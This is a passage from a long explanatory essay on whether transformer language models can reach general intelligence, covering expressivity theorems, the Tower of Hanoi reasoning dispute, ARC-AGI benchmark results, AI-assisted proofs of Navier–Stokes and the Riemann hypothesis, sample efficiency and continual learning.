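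The researchers tested this idea on 1,300 arithmetic problems with 1 to 30 operations. On the longest problems, each of three models was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate when run as an agent than when answering in one response. The overall accuracy of the strongest model, GLM4.5-air, rose from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but other failures, such as badly formatted answers, rose from 11 to 90. On short problems the agent was sometimes no better, or worse, because it had more chances to go wrong. The experiment shows that dividing up a calculation helps modest models, but a test with at most 30 operations can't confirm a theorem about unlimited inputs.

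### The Tower of Hanoi test

The best-known test of how far written reasoning can take a model is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Gary Marcus cited in support of his views. The study used puzzles because their difficulty can be raised gradually and a simulator can check every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player uses three pegs to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player must move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

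The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for most of the models. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

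*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the test measured the ability to write out moves more than the ability to reason. Each move takes about 10 tokens. The table shows how many tokens a full solution needs, and how often a model would succeed if it had an independent 99% or 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

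| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 discs or more, so we can't judge its reasoning from failures at those sizes. But accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, where the solution takes only about 4% of that limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

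That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also made wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disc puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 into the twelve-disc one. A constant error rate doesn't explain the results either. The same model was almost perfect with five discs, and the table shows that at that error rate it should still solve most eight-disc puzzles.

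Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is stronger. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple marked models wrong for not solving it. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, when the puzzle takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggest that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

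Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that a language model system with a code tool can solve the puzzle. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both disputed tests and found that each side had been partly right. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that output length was no longer a problem, and models still began to fail at around eight discs. But when they used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

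Later models can follow much longer procedures. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep a running total while looking up each number in a list. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps in a single response, about as many as the ten-disc puzzle takes, though a running total is simpler to track than a set of pegs. A language model with the surrounding program described earlier solved the puzzle with 20 discs.

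The Apple results show models from early 2025 failing at the Tower of Hanoi, but they don't reveal a limit of the transformer architecture. A simple rule solves the puzzle: on every other turn, move the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and on the remaining turns, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Each move needs little computation, so a transformer with suitable weights could write the moves one at a time.

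### What training finds

Proofs about expressivity don't account for training. A proof that a transformer can simulate any computer relies on weights chosen by hand, which training may never find. For example, researchers have built transformers by hand that can tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, but ordinary training often fails to find a version that works on strings longer than those in the training data. Merrill and colleagues also found that transformers struggled to learn some state-tracking tasks that recurrent networks learned easily, including tasks that no theorem has shown to be impossible for transformers.

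Chain of thought has the same gap. In their experiment, Li and colleagues knew the right intermediate steps and trained the models to write them. On a new kind of problem, a model has to find the right steps itself, and reinforcement learning helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. The intractability proof by van Rooij and colleagues, discussed earlier, does address learning, but only in the worst case.

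### Whether any theorem rules out AGI

No known theorem rules out AGI under either the narrow or the broad reading of "Can transformers reach AGI?" Under the narrow reading, which excludes written reasoning and tools, the TC⁰ result means that no transformer can answer certain questions correctly at every length in a single pass, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be the same. But AGI requires only what people can do, and people can't do this either. Neurons need several milliseconds to respond, so someone who answers in half a second has time for only about a hundred sequential steps. A person watching a thousand cup swaps would have to follow them one by one, and would probably lose track without taking notes.

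Still, the restriction makes AGI in a single pass implausible, because people solve hard problems by thinking for hours. Hardly anyone proposes this, since even a basic chatbot uses each token it writes as input to the next pass.

Written reasoning removes the restriction under the broad reading. The remaining theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, which no finite machine can handle. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and a limited lifespan, so it couldn't do arbitrarily long sums unaided either. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and an agent that keeps its intermediate results in a file works similarly.

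If human thinking is a form of computation, a language model system with enough memory and time could in principle carry it out. Landgrebe and Smith reject that assumption but have not disproved it. The theorems therefore leave the dispute over transformers to be settled by what training can find and the resources it needs.

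## Whether language models can solve problems of a new kind

Many critics believe that language models only recombine patterns from their training data. If the critics are right, no language model, however large, can solve a problem of a new kind or meet a definition of AGI that includes learning unfamiliar skills. Theorems about what a transformer could compute with the right weights don't answer this objection, because they don't show whether training will find those weights. Researchers have therefore had to test the critics' claim by experiment.

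### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

"Recombining patterns" is a vague phrase, but some related terms have exact meanings. Suppose you walk along a straight road with a meter that shows a single number, and you record its reading at every kilometre from 0 to 6. You don't know what the meter measures, but the readings fit the formula √(*x*² + 9), where *x* is the distance along the road in kilometres. The reading is 3 at the start and 5 at the 4 km mark.

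- **Interpolation** fills the gaps between known examples. The formula gives 3.9 at 2.5 km.
- **Extrapolation** goes beyond the examples in a direction they already cover. The formula gives 8.5 at 8 km.
- **Hyperpolation** goes in a direction the examples don't cover at all, such as 3 km into the fields from the 4 km mark.

The known readings all come from the road, but they leave only two simple answers for the reading in the fields. The formula makes sense if the meter shows the distance to an object 3 km to one side of the starting point, since 9 is 3². You can't tell from these readings which side the object is on. If you have walked into the fields on that side, the reading will be √(4² + 0²) = 4. If you have gone the other way, it will be √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2.

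Toby Ord coined the term "hyperpolation" in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), and the road example is adapted from one of his. He formally defines all three terms using weighted sums of the known points, with weights that add up to 1. Interpolation covers the points you can reach with weights between 0 and 1. Extrapolation also allows negative weights and weights above 1. Hyperpolation covers the points that no such sum can reach. People hyperpolate when they see a curved patch of lamplight on a wall and picture the whole cone of light.

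Ord suspected that AI systems lacked originality because they were bad at hyperpolation. He thought one sign of this was that none seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science, which was a fair observation in 2024 but is no longer true.

The claim that models only interpolate is false if taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, shows that new data almost never lie between old data when each example consists of many numbers. Suppose you have seen 1,000 pictures, each made of 12,288 independent random numbers (as many as in a 64 × 64 colour image). A new picture can be a mixture of the old ones only if each of its numbers falls between the lowest and highest values you have seen in that place. Any one number has a 99.8% chance of doing so, but the chance that all 12,288 do is about one in 50 billion.

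Critics usually mean something more abstract, such as mixing known ideas. But whether a problem is a mixture of known ideas depends on how you describe it, and nobody can search trillions of tokens of training text for everything that resembles the problem. To get a clear answer, researchers need an experiment in which they control all of the model's training data.

### A rule withheld from training

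Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, set up such an experiment with two-layer transformers that predict how a row of 0s and 1s changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray picked one pattern and gave the model no feedback on its predictions for it. If that pattern is 111, the model gets feedback only on the other seven:

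| Pattern | Next value | Cells that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 111 | 1 (withheld) | – |

Any method that relies on similarity gets 111 wrong. The three most similar patterns all lead to 0. If all seven patterns vote, 0 wins by four votes to three. Giving more weight to closer patterns widens the margin. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼ for one, two and three differences, 0 gets 3.25 and 1 gets 1.5. Gray proved that several standard prediction methods fail in this way whichever pattern is missing.

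The transformer had another source of information, because Gray made it predict four consecutive steps and feed each prediction into the next. For example, the middle of the row 0011100 should become 10101, but a model that wrongly turns 111 into 0 gets 10001. It then predicts 101 for the three central cells when the right answer is 010, and it does get feedback on those cells.

After short training, 8 of 80 models had learned the withheld entry. Gray then trained models for longer on the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 succeeded. The best were right every time, and Gray confirmed that two of them were computing the odd-or-even rule. A random forest, a conventional method, was right less than 1% of the time with the same data.

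In a second test, a transformer had to work out which two operations linked a set of numbers, with one of the 49 possible pairs of operations missing from its training. On the four missing pairs that Gray examined closely, its average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while the best similarity method never exceeded about 18%. The transformer's accuracy fell by roughly half or more on most of these pairs when it didn't write out intermediate steps.

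These results refute the claim that transformers can never go beyond similarity, and Gray claims no more than that. The models were tiny, the data was artificial, the proof applies only to this rule, and many runs failed. The results don't show that a large language model trained on ordinary text also goes beyond similarity.

The experiment also tests extrapolation, not hyperpolation. If the eight patterns are the corners of a cube, the withheld corner lies outside the other seven but in the same three-dimensional space. The models also needed indirect evidence of the answer. When Gray trained ten models on a related rule and had them predict only one step ahead, none recovered the withheld entries.

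### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a familiar task shows little about intelligence, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge or giving the system more practice. He therefore wanted a test in which every task is new and requires only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist.

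His first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One public practice puzzle uses 3 × 3 grids. Here is a smaller version, with # for a coloured square:

```
# .         # . . .
# #    →    # # . .
            # . # .
            # # # #
```

The rule is to replace each coloured square with a copy of the whole grid, and each empty square with an empty block of the same size.

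In June 2024 Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that a language model was like a store of memorised programs, and that it could fetch one that fitted a familiar problem but couldn't put together a new one. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 supported him, with GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o at about 5%. But that December a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

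In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that often combine several rules. A year later it replaced the puzzles with the games of ARC-AGI-3, in which players have to discover even the goal. The scores rose quickly:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
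| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports the o3 score, and the March 2026 scores come from ARC Prize. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November figures. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results ARC Prize released on December 4 put Fable 5.2 slightly higher, at 81.2%.

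One of the ARC-AGI-3 games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize watched the original GPT-6 Astra play it with a tool for running code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. In other games it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This behaviour is hard to describe as retrieving a memorised program, although Astra had certainly seen many maze solvers in training.

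ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, even in games both could finish. It had tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need. In the adapted setup, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical successful player. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

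### What the setup adds

The standard setup lets a model keep only its visible notes between moves, while the adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

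The adapted setup contains no information about any game. It only lets the model keep using what it has already worked out, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, puts the point strongly. The original Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with this setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% without it. This suggests that Astra could usually discover the rules and that its main difficulty was keeping track of them.

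The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to win under the standard setup. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and a system that depends on its maker's memory features is harder to compare with other systems.

### What practice on similar puzzles adds

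Developers can prepare a model for puzzles of this type without seeing the test. In December 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the number codes for ARC's colours in its reasoning, although they were not in the prompt. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

Small networks can achieve a lot with practice. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That network is far too small to hold a conversation, but its score is more than ten times o3's in 2025.

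A high score on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore show only skill at new puzzles of a familiar type, which is less than Chollet wanted to measure. But such a score doesn't come from memorised answers. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on private puzzles with a system that can run offline.

The games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for, though developers had several months to build similar ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an openly available language model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. Its agents test guesses about a game with a few actions at a time, and save confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful code in files. Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games, but did use reinforcement learning in one of the selected entries. Frieder says no single component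 explains the score. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for Astra or Fable, so it isn't clear how much of their progress came from practice on similar games.

Chollet's standard is stricter than any of these tests. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the gap is closing faster each time. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, less than two years on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls it a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not AGI.

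### The Navier–Stokes problem

If nobody has solved a mathematical problem, its answer can't be in a model's training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it, according to Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*.

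A much bigger result followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time.

A toy calculation shows why the second possibility isn't absurd. Suppose a swirl repeatedly halves in width and doubles in speed. At each stage, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves. Each stage takes a quarter as long as the one before, because the fluid has half as far to go at twice the speed. If the first stage takes a second, infinitely many stages take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. The hard part is to show that the equations permit something like this despite the fluid's viscosity,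 which tends to smooth motion out.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how its system found a proof that they do:

1. Staff gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Staff also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and showed that their solutions can break down.
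3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler result.
4. The groups tried different approaches. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

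The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. A person writing 1,000 words a day would take about 270,000 years to write that much.

The system also built on a human idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on a method that stacks infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce one whose speed grows without limit. Their stacked flow needed a badly behaved outside force, but the rules of the problem require a smooth one, and the AI system supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

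OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it helps to know that a problem can be solved. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

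The proof extends a known method and people directed the search, so a critic can still call it a recombination of known ideas. But if recombination can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for some 90 years, being restricted to it is not much of a limit. Most human mathematicians also work by extending known methods.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The hypothesis implies a limit on the error of a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. There are 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

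Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

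Nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can find new mathematics, but weak evidence that it can create explanations, the ability David Deutsch regards as the core of general intelligence.

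### Proving theorems and asking questions

In August 2026, two weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that choosing which questions to ask and founding new fields matter more in mathematics than proving theorems.

Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. A line of 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols can take about 10¹³⁶ forms. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ makes sense, about 10⁸⁶ remain, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that could settle a question every microsecond would almost never reach one that mattered. Mathematicians find good questions without listing the bad ones, and nobody fully understands how.

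Founding a field makes new questions possible. Nobody could ask about variance or independence before probability theory existed, although the ancient Greeks could have invented it. Ord thinks someone could have explained the geometry of higher dimensions to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody developed it for another two thousand years. Such inventions are the clearest cases of what Ord had earlier called hyperpolation.

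Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI systems can do these things. Without a good measure of whether a question is worth asking, researchers can't test the ability properly, and developers can't easily reward it in training. By contrast, Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes that mathematicians prize solving open problems partly because it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something both new and interesting.

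Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium problem without the abilities Ord describes. He also thinks those abilities matter less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mostly want cheaper training or better models, and they can measure both. Patel may well be right about AI research, but his reply concedes Ord's point about mathematics. If models can only solve problems that people pose, they still lack an ability that people have.

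Proving and asking are less distinct than Ord suggests, however. A long proof depends on finding useful intermediate statements, and the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes must have proposed many of them. But they had a fixed target, so they could judge a statement by whether it brought them closer to the proof. Someone who founds a field has no such target, and may wait decades to learn whether their idea was good.

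### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The same contrast exists well beyond mathematics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long recommended, but suspected that it would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. The models that produced these results in puzzles and programming also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

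Reinforcement learning's need for checkable rewards, discussed earlier, may explain the chasm. But open-ended work may also need an ability that language models lack, such as judging what is worth doing. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this second explanation, because the best models now work out the goals of its games for themselves. However, players are still told when they have finished a level, while someone writing a business plan or developing a new branch of mathematics gets no such signal.

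The size of the gap between how well models do checkable tasks and how well they do open-ended ones is uncertain, because researchers find open-ended tasks hardest to score. Models may be making real progress on open-ended work that is difficult to see. The gap could also grow while models improve at both kinds of task, if they improve faster at the checkable ones.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. If a computer marks the test, its designers will have to decide in advance how to recognise success, so even a perfect score would show invention only on problems whose solutions people already knew how to check.

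## Learning from few examples and learning after training

Critics of language models and many of their defenders agree that today's systems have two weaknesses, which a system may still have even if it can solve unfamiliar problems. The models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data or practice than a person to reach a given level of skill. They also lack continual learning, the ability to gain and keep new knowledge and skills after initial training.

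### A child's words and a model's tokens

A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, for 16 hours a day, takes in

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of 18. Dwarkesh Patel made this comparison in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and put the human total at about 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is near the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

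Single skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world. Language models also need a lot of data for each new skill after pretraining. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking criteria for one kind of office work, and reinforcement learning may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task. Patel suspects that developers have mostly widened and improved the data, as the studies of past progress also suggest, and have done little to make learning more efficient.

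### Disputes over the count

Patel estimates that counting everything people see, hear and feel raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. This narrows the gap, so that a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has received 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person. But people born blind or deaf are still intelligent, so most of this sensory data can't be essential to intelligence.

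Another objection, similar to Karpathy's reply to Sutton, is that evolution has already pretrained people. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its 3 billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte at two bits each, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution must have passed on something more compact, such as a good learning rule and built-in goals. If so, developers haven't yet found a rule as good. Evolution also doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples, when an experienced programmer can learn another language without a hundred teachers.

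Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. However, the Chinchilla formula implies that size alone can't close the gap. Chinchilla's finite size added 0.083 to its loss and its finite data added 0.163. An infinitely large model would have no loss from size, so it could reach the same total with a data term of 0.246. It would need

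1.4 trillion × (0.163/0.246)^(1/0.28) ≈ 320 billion tokens

or about a quarter as many. Patel gives a saving of about ten times for a model whose size and data are in the best balance. Even that is tiny beside a gap of thousands or millions. But the formula describes transformers trained in one particular way, which read each token about once, so a better training method might do more.

The comparison also ignores how much more a model learns than a person does. The news site Transformer suggests in *Teaching AI to learn* that a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. Dividing 100 trillion tokens among 100,000 people gives a billion each, only five times what Patel's young adult has taken in. This understates the gap, because people's knowledge overlaps heavily. Still, training a model on as much text as a child takes in doesn't produce a child's intelligence. In the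 BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words. The best entries learn a good deal of grammar, but none has a ten-year-old's general ability.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, accepts the million-fold figure but argues in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* that it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining happens once, and a company that deploys a finished model cares more about how quickly it learns something new. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models often generalise from a few examples in a prompt about as efficiently as people do. This is plausible for a new writing style, which resembles thousands of others in the training data, but much less certain for a skill unlike anything in that data. The model also loses what it learned from the prompt once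 the prompt is gone.

### Why the weights stay fixed

One reason developers keep a released model's weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys older abilities. For example, a network with two weights might output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It starts with both weights at 1 and correctly turns the input (1, 1) into 2. Training it to turn (1, 0) into 3 raises *w*₁ to 3 but leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because the second input is 0. The network can now do the new task, but it turns (1, 1) into 4. The weights (3, −1) would have worked for both tasks, but the new data included no examples of the old task, so training didn't penalise errors on it.

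Mixing old examples with the new ones would have led to the better solution, and developers often do this, but it gets expensive when the old examples are trillions of tokens. Making the weights hard to change doesn't avoid the problem either, because a network that forgets nothing may be unable to learn. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this trade-off, known as the stability-plasticity dilemma, to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

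The brain may reduce interference by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Artificial networks may also forget less than they appear to. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points to evidence that networks often retain knowledge of an earlier task, and that researchers can recover it fairly easily. There is still little theory of when forgetting happens, but *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) begins to develop one with methods from statistical physics.

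Developers would have reasons to keep the weights fixed even if models never forgot anything. If a public chatbot learned from its users, they could teach it to be racist. A data centre can process many people's requests together only if those requests use mostly the same weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in use is the loss of certification, not the computing time, because every safety review and integration test applies to one version of a model.

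### Byrnes on imitating a learner

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that training a system to imitate a learner doesn't turn it into one. His main example is a network that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error:

1. The game-playing network starts with random weights and keeps adjusting them, so it gets better over a million moves.
2. Developers train a transformer to predict each move in a record of this process, and then freeze its weights.
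3. To go on improving as the player would, the transformer would have to work out the effect of millions of further weight changes, using only the temporary numbers it calculates from its input.
4. In practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it.
5. The transformer can therefore copy the player at the stages in the record, but it won't keep getting better.

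Byrnes thinks the same is true of models that imitate people. A model may be good at imitating someone today, or the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the change from one to the other, at least not well enough to reproduce years spent building a new field.

Byrnes imagines a group of human geniuses who spend 100 years sealed in a data centre, with only a virtual world to live in, and come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doubts that language models with fixed weights could do this, however much text they could read at once. He thinks a model given a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science in its prompt would be unable to understand, criticise and extend it. He accepts that future models might match what the geniuses do in one minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

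The limit Byrnes describes is practical, because a transformer could in principle simulate the training of another network if it wrote enough steps. But training a small game-playing network with a million weights, and changing all of them a million times, produces 10¹² new values. At one token per value, writing them out would take about eight times as many tokens as OpenAI's agents produced while working on Navier–Stokes. The transformer might not need to write every value, though, if a few pages of notes could capture what the network learned.

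Several readers replied that transformers can learn how to learn. In some experiments, researchers train a transformer on records of another system's learning, and it then gets better at a task while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes answers that these models have never clearly beaten the best play in their training records, so they may have learned the game rather than how to learn. He proposes ending the records before the original system has finished improving, to see whether the transformer improves further. One critic offered a chart as a counterexample but later agreed that it wasn't one. Another trained a small recurrent network to copy a simple rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. This is a real success, but the rule is far simpler than anything a person does over a career.

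A stronger reply is that modern models also learn by reinforcement, not only by imitation. As training tasks get longer, a model earns more reward if it can discover something early in a task and use it later. Byrnes thinks this training can't produce an open-ended learner either, for the same reason. Yet the leading models now work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The Navier–Stokes agents, whose weights were presumably fixed, worked for days and built on each other's results, which goes far beyond a minute of expert thought. But they were extending a field whose concepts are common in the training data, so the case Byrnes cares most about remains untested.

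Byrnes warns against concluding from the argument that language models are stupid or can't reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't cover a system that changes its weights in use. A program that collects a model's experiences and repeatedly trains the model on them is itself a learning algorithm, and whether it would work is a separate question.

### Longer contexts and written notes

Developers can avoid changing the weights by keeping more experience in a model's context, the text it can read at once. Several companies offered contexts of one to two million tokens by early 2026. That is about 25 novels, but not much work. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much experience would fit if a program recorded it as screenshots:

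| Context | Computer work recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Up to half an hour |
| 10 million tokens | About six hours |
| 10 billion tokens | About eight months |

The eight months are non-stop, so they contain about as many hours as three years in an ordinary job. Text and sound use far fewer tokens, so 40 million tokens of them might hold several months of experience. But the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the context's length, so a context 10,000 times as long requires 100 million times as much, unless developers use a form of attention that compares fewer tokens.

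Saving notes and retrieving the relevant ones costs far less. Notes are good for storing facts, such as a customer's address or the layout of a company's code, but they may be a poor way to store skills. Byrnes says no set of notepads could replace the 20 years it takes a 15-year-old to become a leading expert.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested notes against changes to the weights. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering questions about biology. Each stage had 500 training examples, and the researchers tracked performance on all three tasks throughout. In a separate experiment, they taught the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The main results were:

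| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA and ACE | Written instructions or notes | Learned quickly, then lost much of the gain on the next task |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | All the weights | Ended at or above its starting score on all three tasks, but struggled to replace outdated facts |
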